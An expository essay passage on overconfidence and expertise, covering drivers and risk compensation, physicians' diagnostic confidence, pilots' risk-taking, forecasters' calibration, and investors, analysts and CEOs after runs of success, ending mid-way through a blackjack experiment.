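Racing drivers have unusually good car control. *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) compared national racing licence holders from three American states with other drivers of the same age and sex. In every state, the racing drivers had more crashes on public roads, more speeding violations and more violations of other kinds. They also reported driving further, but this did not explain the whole difference. The American road safety agency was then considering a "Master Driver's License", and Williams and O'Neill thought their results cast considerable doubt on the idea.

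However, people who choose to race may have been fast drivers before they started racing. The racing drivers also had more non-moving violations, which typically include parking offences, and it is hard to see how skill at cornering would lead to those. At least some of the difference therefore probably comes from the kind of person who takes up racing. Isolating the effect of racing itself would require the same people's driving records from before and after they started.

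The study is evidence against the idea that excellent car control is enough to make someone a safe driver. These drivers' mileage and way of driving more than cancelled any protection their skill gave them. They may not have misjudged anything, since someone who enjoys speed can know the danger and accept it. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Young Novice Drivers* (White, Titchener and Cunningham, 2011) cites a study in which certain groups of young drivers with above-average skill had many accidents because they took risks on purpose.

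### Do people hold their risk constant?

Risk compensation, which offsets part of a gain in safety, could explain some of these results without any change in what drivers enjoy. The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis, that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the level they are prepared to accept. According to his theory, only measures that change how much risk people will accept can reduce accidents in the long run, so better brakes or straighter roads cannot.

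The two claims differ in how much of a safety gain they expect drivers to use up:

share used up = 1 − (actual fall in accidents / fall expected if behaviour had not changed)

Suppose new brakes would prevent 20 of every 100 accidents if everyone drove as before, but they prevent only 15. Drivers have offset a quarter of the gain by taking more risks. Risk compensation is compatible with drivers offsetting any part of the gain, while Wilde's theory predicts that they offset all of it.

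The best-known evidence for Wilde's theory comes from taxis in Munich. Some cars in a fleet had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. The others were identical except that they had ordinary brakes. The encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis* reports that over three years the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often. Wilde concluded that their drivers took more risks because they trusted the brakes to protect them. This was a fair test of his theory. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* explains that the German researchers chose to study anti-lock brakes because they had done well in safety tests but were not yet common.

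However, a safety device can fail to reduce crashes even if nobody drives differently. Crash records from five American states suggest that on wet roads, anti-lock brakes made a car about 32% less likely to run into the car in front and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, so the increase could happen even if the driver in front behaves no differently. The two effects could roughly cancel out in the total number of crashes. Taxi drivers also have more reason than most people to drive faster with better brakes, because a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

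Street lighting gives a clearer case of partial compensation. *Bilisters atferdstilpasning til innføring av vegbelysning* (1996), a study by Norway's Institute of Transport Economics (TØI), found that drivers went faster at night once a road had lights. Video recordings also showed their cars wandering more within the lane on a straight stretch, a sign that they were concentrating less. These changes offset only part of the lighting's safety gain, which contradicts Wilde's stronger claim. The lights also seemed to bring more traffic onto the road after dark, with a larger share of women and older drivers. More night driving increases exposure to accidents, but some of these people may have always wanted to drive at night and not felt safe doing it.

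Full compensation would only return accident risk to its old level, so it does not explain why the Norwegian course raised men's risk. The simplest explanation is that the men overestimated how much they had improved and compensated for the improvement they thought they had made. Suppose a course cuts a driver's risk at any given speed by 10%, but he thinks the cut is 30%. If he speeds up until he feels as much at risk as before, his actual risk will be about 1.29 times what it was (0.9 / 0.7).

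Even this would not prove that he is overconfident. Economists who modelled the Norwegian result suggested that drivers had overestimated the danger before the course. If the man in the example used to overestimate his risk by 30%, he will now judge it almost perfectly, but he will still have 29% more accidents because the course removed a mistaken fear that had made him drive more safely.

### What ordinary experience does

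New drivers become much safer with practice. TØI surveyed about 23,000 Norwegian drivers aged 18 to 20 and found that their accident risk halved within their first nine to ten months of driving. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* notes that crash risk falls steeply in the early months at whatever age people get their licence, so growing up isn't the only reason.

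If drivers held their risk constant, they would have used all this new skill to drive faster or pay less attention. Wilde's defenders could reply that beginners don't yet know how dangerous their driving is, and accept less risk as they find out. That may be true of some beginners, but if the accepted level of risk can shift whenever accident rates do, almost no result could count against the theory.

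Drivers seem to offset some of the safety they gain from skill by taking more risks. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, learners take on greater challenges as their skill and confidence grow, which makes it hard to measure how much safer they have become at any one task. The questionnaire study *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers* describes a cycle in which confident beginners drive faster and closer to other cars, get into situations they can't handle and then become more realistic about their ability. In this account, drivers with enough experience eventually judge their ability correctly.

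*Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* reports a survey in which more experienced young drivers were more likely to both rate their car control highly and have a low regard for safety. Those who did both reported more traffic violations. The researchers call this overconfidence, but they relied on the drivers' own ratings, and experienced drivers may rate their car control more highly because it is better.

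Formal courses have had much less effect than experience, for better or worse. The NSW Department of Education's *What Doesn't Work For Young Road Users and Why* reports that systematic evaluations of driving-skill courses have all found little or no benefit, and sometimes harm, especially when the course included skid control. Similarly, the stronger studies of defensive driving courses in the United States showed no consistent effect on crashes, although many studies reported fewer crashes among graduates. Graduates did commit about 10% fewer traffic violations.

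### Teaching drivers their limits

Several organisations have responded by changing what courses teach. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017), a paper from the International Road Federation, favours teaching drivers to avoid emergencies over teaching them to escape them. Gregersen's experiment suggests that such training can give drivers a more modest view of their skill, but whether it prevents accidents is much less clear.

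*Evaluation of an insight driver-training program for young drivers* (Senserrick and Swinburne, 2001) assessed an Australian course for people aged 18 to 25. *New look driver-training* (Senserrick) reports that participants became more confident about managing hazards but not about their driving overall, which is roughly what the designers wanted. Their answers also suggested that the course protected them against dangerous driving, but knowing which answers their teachers hoped for may have influenced what they said.

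In a larger randomised trial, White and colleagues assigned 242 young drivers to three groups. One group did a difficult computer test of spotting hazards, which was meant to show them their limits. Another was told that a driving simulator would check their claims about their own skill, and the third did neither. Neither treatment had an overall effect on drivers' tendency to think themselves more skilled or less at risk than their peers. Among the more experienced men, the 17 who took the hazard test became more optimistic about their accident risk than the 11 who did neither task, perhaps because they saw getting through a hard test as proof of their ability. But these groups were small and this was one of many comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

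The trial also differed from Gregersen's experiment in focusing mainly on overplacement rather than overestimation. A driver can learn that she loses control on ice and still assume that most people would lose it sooner.

Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg evaluated a Norwegian attempt to match skid training to each learner's attitudes. Instructors tried to put thrill-seekers and risk-takers in the car that would fail a braking demonstration, and cautious learners in the car that would succeed. In the evaluation, 98 learners took this course and 71 took the ordinary one. Confidence rose in both groups, whatever the learner's type, perhaps because all the learners had gained some driving experience. The thrill-seekers and risk-takers had been no more confident than the others to begin with, so the difference the course was meant to correct did not exist. In earlier interviews, they had also complained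 that instructors singled them out.

Learners on the matched course had 28% more slippery-road accidents per kilometre driven than learners on the ordinary course. The 95% confidence interval ran from 29% fewer to 84% more, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. Accidents are so rare that a trial like this would need many more drivers to show whether the matched course helps or harms.

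SWOV finds no sign that courses on preventing skids raise accident risk overall, but drivers who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads. They may drive more carefully on each icy trip but make more such trips.

The most encouraging results come from broader programmes. Austria brings new drivers back for further training several times in their first two years, and SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* reports weak evidence that this may have reduced crash risk. In Australia, Senserrick and her colleagues found that resilience training for young people could still lower their crash risk more than ten years later, according to Scimex's *Resilience training for young drivers reduces long-term crash risk*. Resilience includes resisting pressure from friends, so if the training works, it may do so without changing how well drivers think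 they can control a car.

Norway revised its driver training in 2005 to put more weight on attitudes and self-knowledge. *Ulykkesinnblanding, kjøreatferd og holdninger blant nye bilførere*, an evaluation of the new curriculum, found that drivers licensed in 2011 and 2012 had a lower risk of crashing in their first months of driving alone than drivers licensed in 2004. The improvement was greater among men, but probably mainly because fewer young men owned a car and drove every day.

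## Physicians and pilots outside their usual cases

Drivers hardly ever use what they learn on a skid course, but physicians and professional pilots practise their skills every working day, so they have far more chances to find out what they are good at. Most of their work is routine, though, and years of it may do little to prepare them for a disease or an in-flight failure they have never seen. If an expert's accuracy falls in such a case but her confidence doesn't, she has no reason to slow down, order a test or ask a colleague.

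### Confidence on hard diagnoses

Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested this on 118 general internists in the United States, recruited through an online community of physicians. Each internist diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. For each case, they received the patient's history first, then the physical examination, general test results and finally the definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

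CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes an easier case and a harder one. The easier case was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramps in his lower abdomen, weight loss, anaemia and a positive test for hidden blood in his stool. The harder case was a 68-year-old man with a fever, tiredness, aching joints and pain when he raised his arms, but no swelling.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 10) |
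|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. A confidence rating of 6.4 seems too high for cases that almost everyone got wrong, however the scale is interpreted, although it does not necessarily mean that these physicians expected to be right 64% of the time.

Before the last stage, the researchers also asked the physicians what further help they would want. The more confident the physicians were, the fewer additional tests they requested. On the harder cases, they asked for more reference material, so some of them probably noticed the difficulty, but they generally didn't ask for more tests or consultations.

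The study had no group of beginners, so it can't show that expertise makes the problem worse. Its choice of cases may also have exaggerated the physicians' overconfidence. Suppose nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have disease A and the rest have disease B. A physician who is 90% sure of A every time is perfectly calibrated. But on a hard test made up entirely of patients with B, she will be 90% sure and wrong every time. Physicians may therefore be less overconfident in their clinics than in this study, but they will still misdiagnose the patients with B unless something makes them doubt the usual answer.

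Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to avoid biasing the test in this way. They gave 52 French physicians 60 short descriptions of patients with headaches and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half of the descriptions contained at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck. The physicians rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain), so the researchers could compare it directly with accuracy.

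The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average, so they overestimated their accuracy by about nine percentage points. They did worst on patients with a single warning sign. In the typical case of this kind, 58% of the physicians chose correctly, compared with about 87% when there were no warning signs or several. Their average confidence was about the same regardless of the number of signs. This is a milder form of the pattern that Meyer and colleagues found.

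The physicians were more confident when they were right (88 to 89%) than when they were wrong (82 to 84%), but that is a small gap to rely on when deciding whether to call a colleague. They were also slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case than when they raised a false alarm, although a missed case is usually the more dangerous mistake.

After the physicians had answered all 60 cases, Lakhlifi and colleagues asked them what share they had got right. On average, they guessed about ten percentage points too low, even though they had been overconfident about single cases. Perhaps each answer seemed right to them once they had chosen it, even though they knew they made mistakes.

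The more accurate physicians were also less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Overconfidence in this study is confidence minus accuracy, and the more accurate physicians were no more confident than the others, so their higher accuracy was enough to lower their overconfidence scores.

Written cases may also put experts at a disadvantage. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diseases in which trainee doctors did better if they read a list of the patient's symptoms before looking at a photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse. The list seems to have interfered with their own routine for examining skin. Physicians may therefore diagnose real patients more accurately than they diagnose written cases.

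### Why a wrong answer can feel right

The leading explanation for steady confidence comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree, because Gary Klein had spent his career studying impressive experts and Daniel Kahneman had spent his showing that intuition often fails. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern that supplies the answer. Klein had found that fire commanders usually think of only one plan, imagine how it would play out, and use it if it seems to work. Neonatal intensive care nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

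Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains cues that reliably predict what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Both conditions hold for a commander at a house fire. At a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's supports, useful cues may exist, but the commander has never had the chance to learn them.

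An answer still comes to mind when these conditions are not met. It may come from a rough shortcut, such as the patient's resemblance to a typical case, and it can feel just like an answer that comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to be confident when their evidence fits together well, even if it is weak. Fever, tiredness and aching joints may convincingly suggest a familiar illness but fit several others equally well. A physician with no doubts has little reason to make the effort to check. This would explain why the internists requested so few extra tests on the cases where they needed them most.

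As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung's *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* reviews 77 studies, and some of the findings fit this account. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received additional patient information that had no diagnostic value. In another, a misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, yet their confidence stayed fairly high.

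The internists may also have given almost everything a 6 or a 7 because they weren't used to rating their confidence on a scale. Physicians have good reason to appear certain, because it reassures worried patients, and Meyer told CRICO that rating their own confidence may not come naturally to them. But the more confident internists requested fewer tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Expertise is uneven within a single profession, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor who switches from checking debts to looking for fraud is still reading the same company's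 books, so she may not notice that her judgement is now less reliable.

Klein is more hopeful about experts in strange situations because he regards noticing that a case is abnormal as part of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, are known for seeing that a patient fits no familiar category. He and Kahneman reconcile their views by arguing that experts are often good at noticing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern but poor at telling whether their own intuitions came from skill. On this account, experts would lose confidence when a strange case looks strange but stay confident when it looks ordinary.

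They also repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know. This is nearly true by definition. If anyone who fails to notice the limits of their knowledge is not a true expert, no overconfident physician could be a counterexample.

Believing that you are an expert can make unfamiliar things seem familiar. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for how much they actually knew. To test whether feeling expert was the cause, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them think they knew more about geography. These people then claimed to know more nonexistent places than the others did.

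The quiz changed how expert people felt without making them more expert, so it supports a causal reading. The participants were not professionals, though, and claiming to have heard of a town had no consequences for them. A physician who doesn't recognise a disease has more reason to admit it.

### What experience changes

If experts stay confident because they don't notice unusual cases, experience might help by teaching them to notice more, but the evidence is mixed. Aiyer and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy poorly whatever their experience, but also report that experienced clinicians seem better at identifying complex cases and adjusting their confidence. In one study, experienced clinicians were no more accurate than less experienced ones in their first diagnoses, but were more willing to change them and ask for more information. Such physicians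 could therefore do less harm than novices even if they were equally overconfident at first.

Aiyer and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. If so, a physician could become more confident just by practising for longer. But they did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed. Only 33 of those studies analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, and some of the 33 found underconfidence.

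Confidence doesn't always stop physicians from seeking help. In one study, less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests. But in another, more confident clinicians referred more patients to specialists, perhaps because a physician who is sure what is wrong also knows which specialist to call.

Telling clinicians to reflect on a diagnosis seems to do little good, but an intervention that made them explicitly consider alternatives improved both their accuracy and their calibration. Kahneman and Klein's account would predict this, because a physician who feels certain will find nothing to reflect on but will look for an alternative if asked for a second diagnosis. Klein's "premortem" is a similar exercise for project teams. Before carrying out a plan, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why.

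### Experienced pilots and risky choices

An expert could judge danger well and still choose to take more risk. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) measured both how Turkish helicopter pilots judged risk and how much of it they chose to take. They compared 36 experienced pilots, who averaged 2,412 flight hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school.

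The participants rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, from bird strikes to loss of power, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had actually happened. For the trainees it was −0.04, so their ratings were almost unrelated to frequency. The groups differed most clearly on electrical failures, which were absent from the accident figures. The experienced pilots rated them at 30 and the trainees at 50. Instructors discuss rare and common dangers at similar length, which Thomson and colleagues think may lead trainees to overestimate the rare ones.

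A correlation of 0.29 is still low, but the experienced pilots gave higher ratings to incidents they thought likely to injure or kill someone. They seem to have rated probability and harm together, so we wouldn't expect their ratings to match frequency exactly.

The participants then chose between a safe option and a risky one in each of five written scenarios. In one, a generator has failed and the pilot is flying back to base when someone asks him to make a long detour to pick up casualties from a road accident. In another, young people at a holiday resort wave at the helicopter, and the pilot can fly very low to salute them. Across both groups, people with more flight hours chose more risky options, with a correlation of 0.42. Thomson and colleagues suggest that the experienced pilots may have become overconfident because they fly better.

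Thomson and colleagues did not measure overconfidence, and their scenarios allow for other explanations. In the generator scenario, an experienced pilot who accepts the detour may be acting on his more accurate belief that electrical failures seldom cause accidents. But a pilot who chooses the low pass over the resort probably knows the danger and accepts it. Hitting a wire, water or the ground in very low flight was one of the most common incidents in the accident figures, and both groups rated its risk above 80. The researchers combined the five choices into one score, so we can't tell which kind of scenario produced the correlation.

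The correlation also comes from pooling two groups that differ in much more than flight hours. The trainees had recently taken courses on preventing accidents and may have given the answers their instructors would want. The experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average. Thomson and colleagues think age is an unlikely explanation because another study found pilot error about as common among pilots in their 40s as among those in their early 60s, but that is weak evidence about the difference between men of 23 and men of 34.

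Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots fly a simulated cross-country trip that they had to fly by sight. The weather deteriorated either early or late in the flight, and the researchers recorded how far the pilots continued into it before diverting. The more experienced pilots diverted sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if experience made them reckless.

Pilots who met the bad weather early flew further into it than those who met it late, and judged it more optimistically. If they had continued to avoid wasting the effort they had already put in, those who met it late should have gone further. The pilots who continued therefore seem to have misread the weather, at least in part, and experience seems to have helped others read it correctly. However, the simulated flights posed no physical danger, so the pilots may have been bolder than they would be in the air.

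Accident records could show whether experienced pilots come to more harm in practice, but the answer depends on what one divides the accidents by. Consider two invented groups of pilots:

| | Newer pilots | Experienced pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hours flown per pilot each year | 50 | 400 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 10 | 2 |
| Accidents in the group each year | 5 | 1.6 |
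| Accidents per 1,000 pilots each year | 5 | 8 |

The newer pilots have about three times as many accidents in total only because there are more of them. An experienced pilot is 60% more likely than a newer one to have an accident in a given year, even though his accident rate per hour of flying is one-fifth as high. The rate per hour is the best measure of skill here, but the rate per pilot is more useful to an insurer or the pilot's family.

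Even the accident rate per flight hour can be misleading, because an air force normally sends its experienced pilots on the harder flights, such as a mountain rescue at dusk.

### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters' confidence in rain matches their results almost perfectly. Their work gives them much better feedback than physicians get, so this doesn't necessarily mean they understand their own thinking better.

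A weather forecaster states her confidence as a number and checks it against the weather so often that she can see a pattern in her mistakes. If she says 90% on days when the true chance of rain is 70%, then over 50 such forecasts she would expect about five dry days and get about 15. A physician may see a particular rare disease only once in several years, but she would need dozens of cases to discover an equally large error in her confidence.

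Meyer pointed out to CRICO that clinicians may not learn whether a diagnosis was correct. A clinician who hears nothing may carry on as though it was. Some studies in the review by Aiyer and colleagues found that feedback during training improved clinicians' calibration, which suggests that a lack of feedback contributes to poor calibration.

The forecast also has no effect on the weather, whereas a physician can change the outcome she is trying to predict. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of them developed typhoid because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

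Accidents are too rare for pilots to learn the risks from their own experience, as forecasters do with rain, so they learn from investigations. In the force that Thomson and colleagues studied, a committee goes to the site of each accident, estimates how much pilot error, equipment and maintenance contributed, and sends a report to every unit. The risk of a hydraulic failure stays much the same for years, so a pilot who reads these reports can gradually learn which dangers are common. This may be why the experienced pilots ranked the risks better than the trainees did. But a pilot learns very little about his own skill from a report on someone else's crash, and he can accept all of its findings and still believe he would have landed safely.

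Weather forecasters, too, are less successful outside their routine. According to Kahneman and Klein, they predict temperature and rain better than hail. They also tend to refuse to make judgements outside their competence, and they know that colleagues in other places understand the weather there better. Kahneman and Klein think people learn the limits of their competence in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

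A forecaster who is less accurate about hail than about rain is not necessarily overconfident, because she may also be less sure about hail. But she can't tell from her record on rain whether she is unsure enough about hail, and because hail is rare, she will take much longer to find out.

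## Investors and analysts after a run of success

Every trade gives investors feedback in the form of a gain or a loss, but luck affects each result so much that they can easily interpret their record in their own favour. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit successes to one's own ability and failures to circumstances. An investor with this bias becomes more confident when her shares rise and hardly less confident when they fall.

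### A model of learning from success

*Learning to Be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) presents a mathematical model of how success can make a trader overconfident. The trader starts out not knowing how able he is. In each period he receives information about what a share will pay and trades on it. The information is right more often if he is able. He then finds out whether it was right and revises his opinion of his ability. He follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, except that he gives successes too much weight.

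A simplified version shows what this does. Suppose an able trader succeeds 70% of the time and an unable one 50%, and half of all traders are able. A trader's odds of being able therefore start at 1. Each success should multiply them by 1.4 (0.7 / 0.5), and each failure by 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5). After *s* successes and *f* failures,

odds of being able = (1.4ʷ)ˢ × 0.6ᶠ

where *w* is the number of times the trader counts each success. With three successes and three failures, a trader who counts correctly (*w* = 1) gets odds of 0.59, which is a probability of about 37%. If he counts each success twice, he gets odds of 1.63, or about 62%. He now thinks he is probably able, on a record that suggests he probably isn't.

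The next table tracks the probability that an unable trader who succeeds on exactly half of his trades would assign to being able.

| Trades so far | Successes counted correctly | Successes counted 1.25 times | Successes counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 37% | 43% | 62% |
| 24 | 11% | 25% | 87% |
| 60 | 0.5% | 6% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1% | over 99.9% |

With the milder bias, his estimate is 6 percentage points too high after 6 trades, 14 after 24, and only 1 after 100. The error is small at first because he has few successes to overcount, and it shrinks later because he has so many failures that even biased counting brings him close to the truth. Gervais and Odean therefore expect overconfidence to rise early in a career and then decline.

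Overconfidence declines with experience only if the bias toward counting successes is fairly weak. An unskilled trader who counts each success twice never learns that he lacks skill, and experience makes him more certain that he has it. In this example, learning fails once he counts each success more than about one and a half times. The correction also depends on frequent failures, and someone who learns from disasters that did not happen doesn't have them.

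The most overconfident traders in the model can be better than average, because a trader needs some successes before he can overcount them. After six failures, a trader has a 4% chance of being able, whether successes are counted once or twice. After six successes, correct counting already gives 88%, so double counting can add little. It adds most after four successes and two failures, when the trader puts his chance of being able at 84% and the correct figure is 58%. The correct figure is still above the 50% for traders in general, so he is probably better than most of his colleagues.

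In the model, success produces both a trader's good record and his excess confidence. That excess confidence then reduces his profits because he relies too heavily on his information and trades too aggressively. An employer who notices that her most confident traders have good records might therefore wrongly conclude that confidence helps.

Traders can also mislead themselves by counting only some of their results. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit called the disposition effect. In an experiment reported in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021), people judged their investing ability by the gains and losses they had realised through selling, not by the performance of their whole portfolio. Suppose an investor owns five shares that have each gained $100 and five that have each lost $200. If she sells only the five winners,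 she counts five successes and no failures, although she is $500 down overall. In the example above, five successes alone would put her chance of being able at 84%, but counting the five losers as well would put it at 29%. She would become overconfident even if she gave the correct weight to every result she counted.

### Forecasters after accurate forecasts

Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings every quarter, so researchers can track how their forecasts change after a run of success. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters. Their next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus (roughly the average of other analysts' forecasts). Hilary and Menzly concluded that a short run of success had made these analysts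 overconfident in their ability to forecast earnings.

Regression to the mean could also make successful analysts less accurate, since four good quarters usually involve some luck. But it would only bring their accuracy down towards the average. Some of their success presumably came from ability, so their next forecasts should still be at least as good as other analysts'.

To rule out regression to the mean, a study has to compare successful analysts with other analysts rather than with their own averages. Suppose an analyst beat the median in five of ten quarters, including the first four. She beat it in only one of the remaining six, so her performance seems to collapse after the streak even if chance decided every result.

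Hilary and Menzly report that their result held up under different estimation techniques and control variables. The forecasts' greater distance from the consensus also supports their case. Bad luck with the earnings can't have caused it, because analysts issue their forecasts before anyone knows the earnings.

Managers who forecast their own company's earnings show a similar pattern. Hilary and Hsu (2011), in *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, found that managers who had been accurate for four quarters were less accurate afterwards and diverged more from the analysts' consensus. In HKUST's *Overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (2012), they argue that successful managers come to rely too heavily on private information and give too little weight to public information. The managers' forecasts also became more exact as they became less accurate, as one would expect from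 increasing overprecision. Regression to the mean would not make managers give more exact figures.

However, analysts may make bold forecasts on purpose. A striking forecast can advertise an analyst's talent or persuade clients to trade, which earns her employer commission. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, tried to separate this motive from overconfidence, using nearly 1.4 million quarterly forecasts that 5,306 analysts made between 1985 and 2001. They describe each forecast as a blend:

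forecast = *k* × private estimate + (1 − *k*) × consensus

An analyst's forecasts are most accurate when she gives her private information a certain weight, *h*, which is higher when that information is better. If the weight she actually gives it, *k*, is greater than *h*, she trusts it too much. Researchers can't see her private estimate, so they check whether actual earnings tend to fall above or below her forecast. If the consensus is $1.00 a share and she forecasts $1.10, earnings should be above $1.10 about as often as below it. If they are usually below, she has moved too far from the consensus. Chen and Jiang found that analysts did this on average, especially when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus.

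Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives mattered more than overconfidence in leading analysts to overweight their own information, but they didn't rule out overconfidence. Less able analysts overweighted more, and a good track record went with more overweighting only after Chen and Jiang had controlled for ability. If success had simply made analysts overconfident, ability should have made no difference once track records were taken into account. Analysts also overweighted more on heavily traded shares, where the potential commissions were highest, and weighted information better shortly before a company reported its earnings, when clients would be most likely to remember a mistake. An analyst who didn't know she was exaggerating would have no reason to respond to these incentives.

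They also criticise the use of distance from the consensus as a measure of boldness. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and two analysts privately estimate $1.20. A weak analyst who should give the private estimate a weight of 0.3 but gives it 0.6 will forecast $1.12, which is too bold. A strong analyst who should give it 0.8 but gives it 0.7 will forecast $1.14, which is too cautious, although it is further from the consensus. This flaw in the measure doesn't fully explain Hilary and Menzly's result, because analysts who moved away from the consensus thanks to better information should have become more accurate. Deliberate exaggeration would explain the result, particularly if clients pay more attention to an analyst with a good recent record.

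### Chief executives who keep buying companies

Deliberate exaggeration could explain why some chief executives buy one company after another only if they were willing to lose their own money. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, traced individual chief executives' acquisitions. Newswise's *Researchers link questionable mergers to CEO arrogance* reports that the deals involved public companies between 1980 and 2002, and that Billett and Qian valued each deal by the stock market's reaction to its announcement. On average, a chief executive's first acquisition barely changed the company's value, but later ones reduced it by 1.5%.

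Chief executives were more likely to make another acquisition if their previous ones had performed well, so those who bought again would tend to have been lucky the first time. Regression to the mean can explain why their results got worse, but not why they fell to 1.5% below zero. The average first deal, across lucky and unlucky buyers, roughly broke even, so if luck were the only difference, later deals should have broken even too.

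The chief executives also bought more of their own company's shares, net of sales, before later acquisitions than before their first. A chief executive who wanted to run a bigger company and knew that the deal would lose shareholders money would have little reason to buy shares. The purchases therefore suggest that the chief executives thought their deals would be good for shareholders. But they don't show that past success caused this belief, and later deals could also have been worse because the companies had already bought the best targets.

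Share prices may also misrepresent the value of later deals. *Revisiting Acquirer returns* finds that investors can predict a company's acquisitions reasonably well up to five years ahead, and that announcement returns vary steadily with how likely a bid was. Suppose investors see a 75% chance of a deal that would add 4% to the buyer's value. The share price already includes 3%, so the announcement adds only 1%. Repeat buyers are presumably easier to predict, which would make their good deals look less impressive. But anticipation shrinks losses in the same way as gains, so it can't by itself turn a good deal into a 1.5% loss.

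Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, also found lower announcement returns for overconfident buyers. They measured overconfidence in two ways. One was whether a buyer had made many acquisitions, which assumes part of what the study set out to test. The other, executives' trades in their own company's shares, is more informative.

*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can earn higher returns during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying at once. If so, whether boldness makes or loses money could depend on the market, and a chief executive who succeeded during a wave could easily credit her judgement for gains that came from timing.

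### People who trade too much

Frequent trading can lower private investors' returns. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while those that traded least earned 18.5% and the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, the two groups earned about the same, so the gap between them came from trading costs rather than from worse choices of shares.

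Some investors may knowingly accept those costs because they enjoy trading, but an earlier test suggests that enjoyment isn't the full explanation. *The Courage of Misguided Convictions* (Barber and Odean, 1999) summarises work on 10,000 randomly selected brokerage accounts. Over the following year, the shares that investors bought did about three percentage points worse than the shares they sold, even before costs. Someone who trades for fun has no reason to replace good shares with worse ones, so many of these investors must have misread the information they were acting on.

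Regression to the mean doesn't explain Barber and Odean's 2000 results well, because they grouped households by how much they traded, not by past returns. Even if a lucky year had prompted some people to trade more, regression would have brought their returns back to the average, not several points below the market. *Overconfidence and Asset Pricing* calls overconfidence the natural explanation for such aggressive trading. But the comparison doesn't measure investors' beliefs or show that earlier success made them trade more. It supports the last step in Gervais and Odean's model, that trading too much lowers returns, but doesn't test the learning process.

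### Confidence and betting at blackjack

Laboratory experiments can change people's confidence directly. Stone, Parker and colleagues did this with blackjack, a card game in which the best play in each situation is known, in *Thinking without knowing* (2023). In their first study, 118 students answered 40 questions about strategy. They were 80% confident on average and right 62% of the time. They then played 20 hands in which the dealer's cards were the same for everyone, so that weak dealer cards couldn't make some players bolder than others.

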